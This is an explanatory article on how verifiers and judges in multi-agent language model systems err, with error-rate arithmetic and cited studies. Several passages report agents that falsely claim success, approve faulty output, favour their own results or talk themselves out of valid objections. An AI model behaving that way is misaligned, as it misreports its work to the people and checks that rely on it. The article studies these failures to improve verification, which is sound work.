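# Reliability of verifiers and judges in multi-agent language model systems

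## What verifiers and judges do in a team of language model agents

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language model agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, then uses the results to choose its next action, and repeats this until it finishes or something stops it. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one job and pass results to each other as messages or files. Each agent has its own instructions and its own context window, which is the text the model can take into account at that moment. The agents are often copies of a single model with different instructions.

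In many of these systems, some agents, called generators, produce work and others check it. A verifier, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, accepts or rejects one piece of work. A judge scores work or chooses between several pieces. People in the field use these terms much more loosely. *VReAct* (2026), a design for building checks into agent systems, lists self-critique, confidence estimation, reranking and formal proof among what people call verification. All of these checks can be wrong, and a system that relies on one takes on its mistakes.

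### From a piece of work to a verdict

Suppose a booking site needs a function that counts the nights between two dates. The generator writes one and reports that it is done. The verifier receives the task and the code, writes a few tests and runs them. For a stay from 30 December to 2 January, the function returns minus 362 nights, because it compares days of the year and ignores the year. The verifier rejects the code, and the generator tries again. This time the tests pass, so the verifier accepts the function and the orchestrator (the program or agent that runs the others) adds it to the site.

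No step in this chain has shown that the function is correct. The new version might divide the elapsed hours by 24 and round down, which loses a night whenever the clocks go forward during a stay. Unless a test covered such a stay, the verifier would have passed a wrong function. A verifier can just as easily reject a correct function, for example if its tests count the day of departure as a night.

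As an invented example, suppose there are 100 such functions and a careful engineer later determines which ones work. The engineer's answer is the ground truth, meaning the correct verdict as established by something more trustworthy than the verifier being tested.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong work | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

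Five quantities come out of this table.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the generator's work that is correct before any checking | 70 of 100, or 70% |
| True accept rate | Share of correct work that the verifier accepts | 63 of 70, or 90% |
| False reject rate | Share of correct work that the verifier rejects | 7 of 70, or 10% |
| False accept rate | Share of wrong work that the verifier accepts | 9 of 30, or 30% |
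| Accepted accuracy | Share of accepted work that is correct | 63 of 72, or 87.5% |

The true accept rate is also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, the false accept rate is also called the false positive rate, and accepted accuracy is also called precision. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models, uses these other names and calls the difference between accepted accuracy and base rate the verifier gain. Here the verifier gain is 17.5 percentage points.

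Accepted accuracy is the number that users of the system care about, and it depends on the generator as well as the verifier. If the same verifier checks a weaker generator's output, with only 30 correct functions in 100, it accepts 27 correct functions and 21 wrong ones. Accepted accuracy falls to 56%, although neither of the verifier's error rates has changed. Plain agreement with the ground truth is also a poor guide. The verifier in the table agrees with the engineer 84% of the time, but accepting every function would give 70% agreement.

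The harm from a false reject depends on whether the system tries again. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, considers a loop that generates new answers until one passes, and points out that rejecting correct answers there lowers throughput but does not affect precision. That holds for the idealised loop, but the trade-off gets worse if the verifier rejects some kinds of correct answer much more often than others. If there is no second attempt, a false reject discards a correct answer.

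Published counts need careful reading because papers differ on which outcome they call "positive". *RARE* (2026), a framework for testing document retrieval, used a language model to filter out unsuitable information and badly formed questions, and eight researchers then labelled 480 items by hand. In the information stage, the filter passed 112 good items and 8 bad ones, and rejected 69 bad items and 51 good ones. The paper treats "Fail" as the positive class, so its false negatives are false accepts. In this sample, the false accept rate is 8 of 77 bad items, about 10%, and accepted accuracy is 112 of 120 passed items, about 93%. The paper instead reports 4.2% false negatives, which is the 20 false accepts from both stages divided by all 480 items, including the good ones. The sample also contains equal numbers of passed and failed items by design. This has little effect on accepted accuracy,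 but it distorts the false accept and false reject rates unless the filter normally fails half of the items it receives.

### Where the checking happens

The simplest place for a checker is at the end, where it accepts or rejects work before release. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a product that works this way. Several agents look for bugs in a proposed code change, then a verification step checks their findings against the code's actual behavior to filter out false alarms. The checker is judging bug reports, so a false accept means a programmer reads about a bug that does not exist, and a false reject means a real bug goes unmentioned. The review is advisory, since a human still approves the change. Anthropic reports that the share of its own code changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this does not measure how often the comments are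 right.

A builder can also check after each step, before later work builds on a mistake. An engineer at Anthropic described such a system in March 2026. A planner expanded a one-sentence request for a game maker into 16 features over ten rounds of work, called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator (a verifier, in the terms above) agreed in writing on what "done" would mean; the third sprint alone had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running application, and the sprint failed if any score fell below a fixed threshold. With a stronger model, the engineer dropped the sprints and ran the evaluator only once, at the end. The evaluator was now unnecessary overhead on tasks the new model handled well alone, but it still helped on the harder parts.

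The timing of a check matters more for agents that act on the world than for code in a draft. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes checking a whole plan before execution, checking each action just before it runs, and examining the complete log afterwards. Examining the log helps with auditing but cannot prevent harm during the run. Checking the whole plan can prevent harm, but many agents choose their steps as they run, so they have no complete plan to check beforehand.

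A judge that selects among several attempts only has to rank a good attempt above the bad ones, which it can do without deciding whether any of them is correct. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of selection on 89 command-line tasks with five recorded attempts each. All five attempts had passed in 50 tasks and none had in 3, so the choice mattered in only 36. A judge that scored the transcripts chose a passing attempt in 24 of those. A system built on the same model, which ran checks in a reconstruction of each attempt's final environment, was credited with 30. The comparison may slightly favor the second system, because a tie counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed, and its verdicts, which used only a few grades, tie more easily than numerical scores. Judges can also select by elimination. In the tournament pattern in Anthropic's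 *A harness for every task* (2026), agents attempt the same task in different ways and a judging agent compares the results two at a time until one is left.

In a debate, agents defend different answers or criticize each other's, and a judge rules on the exchange. The judge may have little besides the arguments to go on, so it is in a weaker position than a verifier that can run the code it is checking. Some designs have no judge and let the agents argue until they agree or vote.

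The last place for a reviewer is inside a revision loop, where its criticism goes back to the generator. The Anthropic engineer used such a loop for web design, with 5 to 15 rounds per page and runs of up to four hours. Later versions tended to be better, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle. In mathematics, a Google DeepMind agent called Aletheia generates, verifies and revises proofs in ordinary language. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), it autonomously solved four open Erdős problems in a study of 700. A mistaken reviewer does more damage in a loop than at a gate, because the generator may act on the criticism and spoil correct work.

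### Where the truth comes from

Two verifiers in the same place can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on what their verdicts rest on. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a conceptual paper, classifies verifiers mainly by this basis. Its scale runs from a model's own declaration, through rules derived from the task and then independent ground truth, to formal proof systems near the top. A designer probably needs to distinguish only three broad sources: a program that executes or proves something, outside evidence, and a model's opinion.

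Deterministic programs, such as compilers and test runners, give the firmest verdicts. *VReAct* reserves the word "gate" for these checks. A gate returns the same verdict every time, but it passes any error its rule does not cover, like the one in the booking function in the week the clocks change. Models increasingly write these programs too. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well models do this, found that many of their verifiers reject all work, even when it is correct. In one batch of 222 verifiers, about a third did this, and they produced more than 93% of the false rejections. A designer can catch this fault by running a new verifier on a few pieces of work known to be correct.

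Formal proof goes further, because a small program confirms every step of a proof written in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check. In August 2026, OpenAI released results on ten open problems, all with Lean certificates. Yin's caution concerns systems in which a language model also translates the problem into Lean. The checker then guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question.

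Outside evidence includes retrieved documents, measurements and the state of the files that an agent leaves behind. Sun and colleagues distinguish the record of a run from the world after it. A log line reporting that a file was saved is evidence from the record, while opening the file gives evidence from the world. In their system, the record alone cannot settle a question about the delivered result. If a check crashes or nobody can carry it out, it contributes no support. A verifier that returns no verdict is abstaining, so the two-by-two table needs a third column for abstentions. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) observes that retrieval and logic checks often produce a mixture of cues without a calibrated level of confidence, so in practice a model usually interprets the cues, which reintroduces some opinion.

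A judge can give an opinion without running a test. This takes little effort, and for questions such as whether a page looks generic, there may be no test to run. Yin argues that asking another language model does not turn an opinion into independent ground truth, since the two models may share sources of error. A judge can also identify a real fault and still approve the work. The Anthropic engineer saw early evaluators do this after arguing themselves out of their objections.

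### How models came to check other models

Using one language model to grade another became common in 2023. By then, chatbots were giving long, open-ended answers that couldn't be marked with an answer key, and human graders were slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried three ways of using a model as a judge: comparing two answers, scoring one answer, and grading against a reference solution. GPT-4, the strongest judge they had, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

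The same paper already reported most of the problems with model judges. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases, and an early Claude model in 24%. On a small set of mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when given a reference solution. The 80% figure therefore measured agreement with people's preferences and was only weak evidence of whether the judge could recognise a correct answer. Purpose-built judges still followed quickly, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus among them.

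Later that year Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether a model could improve its reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. The model answered a question, criticised its answer, and answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Earlier studies had reported improvements, but some of them had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which protects every answer that is already right. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers in this way, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the common-sense test. A debate between three copies of a model reached 83.0% on the mathematics problems with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine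 responses reached 88.2%. These models are long out of date, but Lu and colleagues still found the smallest gains when newer models checked their own work.

In 2025, Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues at UC Berkeley analysed traces from multi-agent systems, the logs of what the agents wrote and did, and built a taxonomy of failures called MAST. They used grounded theory, deriving their categories from the traces instead of fixing them beforehand, and built a language model judge to apply the categories at scale. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the analysis covered more than 200 traces from seven frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Specification issues made up 41.77% of failures, misalignment between agents 36.94%, and task verification problems 21.30%.

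A later version of the taxonomy has slightly different shares, so two sets of figures circulate. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, gives 23.5% for verification. The breakdown in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) adds up to the same total: 6.2% for stopping too early, 8.2% for missing or incomplete verification, and 9.1% for incorrect verification, where an agent approves faulty output. Meiklejohn calls verification the largest group, but it is the smallest of the three in both versions. These figures are shares of recorded failures, so they do not measure how often a verifier errs when a system has one. They may also understate how much checking could help, because a good verifier of the final output would have stopped some of the bad work that MAST files under the other two groups.

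Verifying agents have since become a standard part of coding tools. In June 2026 Anthropic described a feature that lets Claude write its own multi-agent workflow for a task, and listed six common patterns:

- classify-and-act, which sorts a task and sends it to a suitable agent
- fan-out-and-synthesize, which splits a job among agents and merges their results
- adversarial verification, in which a separate agent attacks each agent's output against set criteria
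- generate-and-filter, which produces many ideas and keeps those that survive checking
- the tournament
- loop until done, which keeps starting agents until a stop condition holds

Adversarial verification, generate-and-filter and the tournament all depend on a verifier or a judge, and a loop needs a way to tell when the work is finished. Anthropic argues for separate agents because a single long session tends to stop early, lose track of its original goal, and favor its own results when asked to verify them. Anthropic's article also cautions against using too many agents, since most ordinary coding tasks do not need a panel of five reviewers. It gives no error rates for any of the checkers.

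## Working out how much a verifier can add

The generator's base rate and the verifier's two error rates are enough to predict how accurate the accepted work will be. Write p for the base rate, t for the true accept rate and f for the false accept rate. Of everything the generator produces, a share pt is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. Accepted accuracy is the correct part of what passes:

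accepted accuracy = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the generator is right 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct work and 20% of wrong work. Out of 100 pieces of work, the verifier accepts 36 that are correct and 12 that are wrong, so 75% of the accepted work is correct. The table changes one rate at a time.

| | p | t | f | Accepted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 75% |
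| Half as many false accepts | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% |
| No false rejects | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 77% |
| Weaker generator | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 33% |

If a share p of all pieces is correct, and a verifier accepts correct pieces at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, the ratio of correct to wrong among accepted pieces is p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f. With p = 0.4, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, that is 2:3 times 4.5, or 3:1. Halving f doubles the ratio to 6:1, while removing every false reject raises t only to 1 and multiplies the ratio by 1.11. A verifier adds nothing when t equals f, and when t is below f, accepted work is worse than unchecked work.

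A designer can also use the formula to find the false accept rate a verifier needs. For 95% of accepted work to be correct, the ratio of correct to wrong accepted pieces has to be 19:1. With t = 0.9, that requires a false accept rate of about 3% when p = 0.4, and about 0.5%, or one wrong piece in 190, when p = 0.1. Weak generators therefore need much better verifiers than strong ones do, which is awkward because people often add a verifier when the generator is weak.

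### Trying again until something passes

Many systems generate another attempt after a rejection. If p, t and f are the same for every attempt and attempts are independent, each attempt passes with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f, which is 0.48 in the example. An attempt that passes is correct with probability pt/s, or 75% in the example, regardless of how many attempts were rejected before it. A system that allows at most N attempts ends with a correct result with probability (pt/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

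| Attempts allowed | Correct result | Wrong result | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| 2 | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| 5 | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| No limit | 75% | 25% | 0% |

Resampling raises the share of tasks with a correct result from 36% to at most 75%, however many attempts are allowed, compared with 40% from accepting every first attempt. But the share with a wrong result grows in the same proportion.

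This ceiling hardly matters at small budgets. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) compares a real verifier with one that has the same true accept rate but no false accepts. It proves that, over N attempts, false accepts lower the success rate by at most N times f, where f is the average false accept rate. If f is 1%, the loss over five attempts is at most five percentage points. The bound is of little use when N times f is large.

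Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes extra attempts less accurate than the table suggests. If t and f stay the same but the generator is right 70% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, the average base rate is still 40%, and 75% of the work that passes on the first attempt is correct. The easy tasks mostly pass early, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks. The share of passing work that is correct drops to 64% on the second attempt, 52% on the third and 38% on the fifth. With no limit on attempts, the overall accuracy of accepted work falls to 62%.

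The system should therefore give up at some point, even if attempts use no resources. If a wrong result does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only if work that passes the verifier on that attempt is correct more than c/(1 + c) of the time. For c = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the best limit in this example is three attempts. For c = 2 it is 67%, so the system should try once. For c = 4 it is 80%. Even work that passes on the first attempt is correct less often than that, so the system should not try at all.

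*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is the standard statement of this limit. At the time, many people hoped that a cheap model could match an expensive one by trying repeatedly until its code passed the tests. The researchers used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original unit tests served as the verifier, and much larger hidden test suites from the extended versions of both benchmarks provided the ground truth. Most models wrote at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. After the researchers excluded tasks with inconsistent tests, the verifier had no false rejects, so t was 1 and f was the only possible source of verifier error.

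The weaker a model was on single attempts, the larger the share of its passing code that was wrong. For several models, the share of passing code that was correct was still lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of attempts could have closed the gap. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile code that happens to pass. That may be true, but the formula predicts the same correlation even when the verifier has identical error rates on every model, because a weaker model produces more wrong code for it to let through. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, less than 90% of passing code was correct.

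The researchers then set a penalty for accepting wrong code. When the penalty for a false accept was four times the reward for a correct solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, and across settings it was often below ten. When the penalty was high enough, it was zero. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, however, false accepts built up slowly and the best number was much higher, especially when the penalty was low. The paper does not explain the difference.

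These models are long out of date, but the argument requires only a false accept rate above zero, and later work still uses it. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relationship for selecting training data when a model is trained on its own accepted answers. It also notes that sampling heavily on hard problems changes which answers end up in the data, even though the number of samples does not appear in the formula.

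Whether a small model can catch up with a larger one depends on how good the verifier is, which changes the earlier practical conclusion that it cannot. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) had a small model write and run code to check the calculations in its own answers. Answers that failed were thrown out, and the model scored the rest. With this filter and repeated attempts, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 8 billion on the MATH benchmark. The paper also proves, for a simple case with a generator that is right half the time, that accuracy rises whenever the verifier catches more of the wrong answers, and both results fit the formula.

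### Choosing among several attempts

The ceiling above applies to a verifier that accepts or rejects each attempt separately, with the system keeping the first or a random one that passes. A judge that compares attempts can do better, because it can use differences between two attempts that would both have passed. Its success splits into two factors:

chance of success = (chance that at least one attempt is correct) × (chance that the judge picks a correct one when there is one)

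Researchers call the first factor coverage. If every task has base rate p and attempts are independent, coverage after N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 92% for p = 0.4 and N = 5. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, which has the same average base rate, coverage is 70%. Calculating coverage from an average base rate therefore usually overestimates it, so it is better to count how often a batch of real attempts contains a correct one.

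*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) measured both factors on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, solved 67.0% of tasks in a single run. Over eight runs, it produced at least one correct patch for 79.0% of tasks. The selector, which never saw the hidden tests that decide correctness, used critics to reject bad patches, compared the remaining patches two at a time, and kept the one with the best record. The patch it kept was correct on 76.4% of tasks.

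By the split above, the selector chose a correct patch on 97% of the tasks where one existed. That figure overstates its skill, because on many tasks most of the eight patches were correct and a random choice would have done well. Sunkaraneni and colleagues use a stricter measure, the share of the available improvement that the selector captured. It gained 9.4 of a possible 12 points, or 78%. Of the 118 tasks the system still failed, 105 had no correct patch to choose, so even a perfect selector would have solved only the other 13. Doubling the runs to 16 also helped little, raising coverage by only 0.2 points.

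Selection worked less well when the judge had less information. The researchers took a fixed batch of patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, with almost identical coverage of 79.2%. Without access to the project's code, a judge preferred the correct patch in only about 54% of comparisons between a correct and a wrong one, counting ties as half, and captured 24% of the available improvement. With access to the code, it was right in about 59% of comparisons on the same patches and captured 40%. In other tests, a simple rule beat a weak judge, and a judge that tended to prefer incorrect candidates did worse than no selection.

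In theory, repetition can make even a weak judge reliable. If each vote favors the correct attempt with probability 1/2 + σ, and votes are independent, the chance that a majority of r votes gets a pair wrong is at most e^(−2rσ²). Guaranteeing an error below 5% from this bound takes about 940 votes at σ = 0.04 and 185 at σ = 0.09. The bound is conservative, but it assumes independent votes, and a model asked the same question again tends to repeat its mistake. On the GPT-5.4 nano patches, one vote per pair gave 75.5% at $0.97 per task, three votes gave 76.2% at $1.10, and further voting added little.

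Comparing attempts in pairs seems to matter more as the number of attempts grows. On GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems, a critic that scored attempts one at a time gave several the same top score on 56% of problems, rising to 93% as the batch grew, and it captured less of the available improvement. Pairwise comparison kept capturing 77% to 80% of that improvement. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) found a similar advantage on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, where pairwise comparison reached 90.0% and separate scoring 83.3%, although the pairwise method used twice the checking budget.

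### Fewer false reports, the same number of solved tasks

A verifier at the very end of a job, with no second attempt, can only stop a wrong result from going out as a finished one. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) measured this in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, using simulated customer service in which agents change orders and issue refunds in a shop's database. A harness is the software around a model that plans its work, runs its tools and checks whether it has finished. The study's basic verifier used the same model as the agent, read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and could not look at the database.

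| Retail episodes | Verifier rejected | Verifier did not reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | 16 | 76 | 92 |
| Invalid outcome | 83 | 54 | 137 |

The verifier caught 61% of the invalid outcomes and missed 54. In six of those 54, the agent had never claimed to be finished, which leaves 48 false reports of success. Without the verifier's rejections, there would have been 131. False reports fell from 57% to 21% of all 229 episodes, for less than one cent extra per episode. Among the episodes that the verifier let through, 58% were correct, compared with a base rate of 40%, which is a big improvement but still too low for a shop to trust the result.

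The agents with a verifier solved 40.2% of tasks, against 37.9% for the plain agents. The verifier can't have caused this difference, because it ran after the benchmark had scored the outcome and the agent got no chance to fix anything. In a separate retail experiment, giving agents a prewritten plan for the task did improve success, by 7.2 percentage points over giving them the same amount of shuffled text (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4).

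Zhang and colleagues count a correct outcome as a success even if the verifier withheld it, which favors the verifier. A user who receives only accepted results would get 76 correct ones instead of 92. The verifier gave up those 16 correct results to stop 83 wrong ones. Assuming a withheld result is worth nothing, the verifier was worth having if a false report does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct result does good. The trade-off was worse in a smaller airline test, where the verifier caught the same 61% of invalid outcomes but rejected 7 of 17 correct ones. Rejecting a result at the end also can't undo a refund the agent has already paid.

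Agents with an evaluator and a repair procedure solved 36.2% of the retail tasks, slightly fewer than the plain agents, at about twice the cost. These are pooled averages over unequal samples, so the small drop means little, but the lack of improvement is more informative. A repair loop needs a verifier that notices the fault and an agent that can fix it, and these agents were failing most of their tasks to begin with.

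### Checking before the final answer

Checking earlier could in principle increase the number of tasks solved, because a good choice at one step gives the next step a better starting point. Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MAS-ProVe* on six multi-agent frameworks built on GPT-5-Mini. Three used a fixed arrangement of agents, and three adapted the arrangement to the question. At each step, the system generated three possible continuations, a verifier picked the best, and the system continued from it. A step was either one agent's output or a full round of the system. The tests were two years of AIME problems and GAIA, a set of questions that require searching for information.

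The table gives average accuracy over three runs, first without checking and then with a language model judge choosing each agent's output.

| Framework | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 74.1 → 81.1 | 61.9 → 63.0 | 31.1 → 30.3 |
| AFlow | 65.7 → 76.4 | 59.7 → 58.3 | 11.5 → 21.7 |
| ADAS | 62.5 → 73.3 | 54.2 → 58.3 | 19.3 → 20.9 |
| MaAS | 76.4 → 80.6 | 58.3 → 61.1 | 21.0 → 26.9 |
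| DyLAN | 81.1 → 85.6 | 65.6 → 70.0 | 19.4 → 18.1 |
| MAS-Zero | 37.8 → 47.8 | 35.6 → 42.2 | 10.5 → 17.4 |

Venkataramani and colleagues conclude that checking steps does not consistently improve performance. With the judge, however, accuracy rose in 15 of the 18 comparisons when it checked steps, and in 14 of 18 when it chose between full rounds. But most of the gains are small next to the noise. A year of AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth at least three percentage points, and the ADAS result for 2024 has a standard deviation of almost 13 points over its three runs. The checked systems also generated three continuations per step, so they used far more compute than the systems they beat. Scoring models trained to grade reasoning did worse than the judge in most settings. One cut MAS-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 35.6% to 20.0%.

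The gains came mostly from problems that a system already solved some of the time. With the best settings, it solved more of these in all three runs. It rarely became reliable on problems that it had failed in every run. The coverage limit applies to continuations too, since the judge can't pick a useful one if none of the three leads toward the answer.

Other evidence on step checking is more encouraging. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* used its method to choose an agent's next action in customer service and command-line tasks, and success rose steadily as the number of candidate actions per step increased from one to nine. This may be because an action such as a shell command is easier to judge than a fragment of a discussion between agents, though nobody seems to have tested that explanation directly. A later section covers how errors build up over long chains of steps.

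A verifier can also check the agents themselves before they start work. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) describes a program that reads a task description and builds a team of agents for it. A verifier then checks that each agent's code loads, and it also simulates the agent's behavior on sample inputs. If a check fails, the design goes back to the stage that caused the failure. Removing the verification stage lowered the system's score from 82.7 to 75.6 on DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic. That 7.1-point loss was larger than the loss from removing web research (5.5 points), planning (3.5) or the initial analysis of the task (2.4).

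The result is weak evidence for verification in general because it comes from one run on one benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Removing the stage also removed the repairs it triggered, so the 7.1 points measure the combined effect of checking and repair. Still, the contrast with the retail verifier makes sense, because a fault in an agent's instructions will damage every answer that depends on them, and finding it before the run leaves time to fix it.

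### Dividing a budget between generating and checking

There is no general formula for dividing a budget between generating answers and checking them. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on automated discovery, explains why for systems that generate many candidates and check only some. In these systems, the best split depends on how quickly quality drops down the ranked list of candidates, which varies by ranking method. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (2026) solves part of the problem by showing how to spread a fixed checking budget over existing answers. Its adaptive method used the budget more efficiently than checking everything equally. The paper lists how to divide a budget between generating and checking as an open problem.

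For a particular system, the arithmetic is easy once the rates are known. In an invented example, each attempt costs 10 cents and is right 40% of the time. A quick check costs 1 cent and has a false accept rate of 20%. A thorough check costs 10 cents and has a false accept rate of 5%. Both accept 90% of correct work, and the system stops at the first attempt that passes.

| Most it may spend per task | With the quick check | With the thorough check |
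|---|---|---|
| $0.22 | 2 attempts: 55% correct, 18% wrong | 1 attempt: 36% correct, 3% wrong |
| $0.60 | 5 attempts: 72% correct, 24% wrong | 3 attempts: 71% correct, 6% wrong |
| $1.20 | 10 attempts: 75% correct, 25% wrong | 6 attempts: 88% correct, 7% wrong |

On a small budget, making more attempts solves more tasks than checking thoroughly. At 60 cents the two designs solve almost the same number, but the quick check lets through four times as many wrong results. Above 60 cents, further attempts add almost nothing with the quick check, while the thorough check can still improve. If wrong results are expensive, the thorough check is the better choice at a much smaller budget, possibly even at 22 cents. These comparisons assume that all tasks are equally hard. With a realistic mix, later attempts add less in both columns.

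A verifier that uses less compute is sometimes good enough to be the better choice, and the compute saved can go into more attempts. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) compared verifiers that only output a score with verifiers that write out their reasoning first, and found the score-only verifiers more practical under realistic compute budgets.

When a judge chooses among attempts, a trial on tasks with known answers shows whether to improve the judge or the generator. The builder needs to measure the success rate of a single attempt, the coverage (the share of tasks that at least one attempt in the batch solves), and the success rate after the judge has chosen. The GPT-5.4 nano system was 2.6 points below its coverage and 23.6 points below solving every task. Better judging could add at most 2.6 points, so it made more sense to use a different generator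 or a mixture of generators that fail on different tasks. With the Qwen patches, the judge was still almost 10 points below coverage even with access to the code, so improving the judge made more sense.

The last decision is how to divide attempts among tasks. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) addresses the case where the builder knows each task's success rate p, assigns all attempts in advance and has no verifier. If a task has already had k attempts, one more adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance that at least one is correct. This gain is largest when p = 1/(k + 1), so a second attempt adds most on a task with a 50% success rate, and a fifth on a task with a 20% success rate. The best plan gives most attempts to tasks of medium difficulty and none to those that are hopeless at the given budget, whereas builders commonly give the hardest tasks the most attempts.

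Builders seldom know these success rates beforehand, but they can use a verifier's rejections to help estimate them as the work goes on. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, four rejections in a row mean a 97% chance that the task is hard. If the verifier then accepts a fifth attempt, that attempt is more likely to be wrong than right.

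## Measuring how often a verifier is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the builder knows the verifier's error rates, but people often rely on a model's verdicts without measuring how often they are wrong. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis which found that fewer than 8% of language-generation papers using a model as a judge explicitly checked it against human judgment. Many of the "judges" in the studies below accept or reject one answer at a time, so they count as verifiers here.

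### The procedure

1. Collect work from the generator that the system will actually use, on the kind of task it will actually get.
2. Establish the ground truth for each item without looking at the verifier's verdict.
3. Count the wrong items, and collect more if there are too few.
4. Run the verifier exactly as the finished system will run it, with the same model, instructions, tools and time limits.
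5. Report the true accept rate and the false accept rate separately, with the number of items behind each.

Establishing the ground truth usually takes the most work. Thorough tests can settle some questions, and experts have to settle the rest. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends that experts write the criteria, label the same items independently, discuss their disagreements, and repeat with fresh items. If the experts can't agree, the verifier's apparent errors partly reflect how vague the criteria are. The verifier's instructions and examples also must not include the labelled items or close variants, such as other attempts at the same task.

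Models can also supply the ground truth. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared 60 verifier designs on 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects. When at least 90% of the designs agreed on an answer, the study used their majority verdict as the ground truth, and people resolved the other 47 cases. The designs scored between 92.7% and 98.3%. But this method counts a mistake as correct when nearly all the designs make it, so the true figures may be lower.

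Weak tests cause a similar problem. If the tests miss a fault, the faulty code is labeled correct. The builder then records a true accept if the verifier also misses the fault, which makes the verifier look safer than it is, and a false reject if the verifier finds it.

A random sample often contains too few wrong items to measure how many the verifier catches. In Jarmak's example, 20 of every 1,000 items in a stream are clearly defective, so a random sample of 100 contains about two, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak suggests sampling more of the rare cases, for example 40 defects alongside 40 routine items and 40 borderline ones. Any overall figure, such as accepted accuracy, then has to weight these groups by how common they are in the stream.

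### Why one accuracy figure misleads

If 90% of the work is correct, a verifier that accepts everything has 90% accuracy but catches no errors. Balanced accuracy is a common measure meant to correct for this. It averages the share of correct work accepted, t, and the share of wrong work rejected, 1 − f, which gives (t + 1 − f)/2. A verifier that accepts everything scores 50%.

Chance-corrected agreement, usually Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each says "pass":

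kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In Jarmak's example, two raters each pass 90 of 100 items and disagree on 10. They agree on 90% of items, but they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Kappa depends on the base rate, as the first two rows of this table show for a single verifier.

| Verifier | Base rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
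|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.9, f = 0.2 | 50% | 85% | 85% | 0.70 |
| t = 0.9, f = 0.2 | 95% | 89.5% | 85% | 0.39 |
| Accepts everything | 95% | 95% | 50% | 0 |

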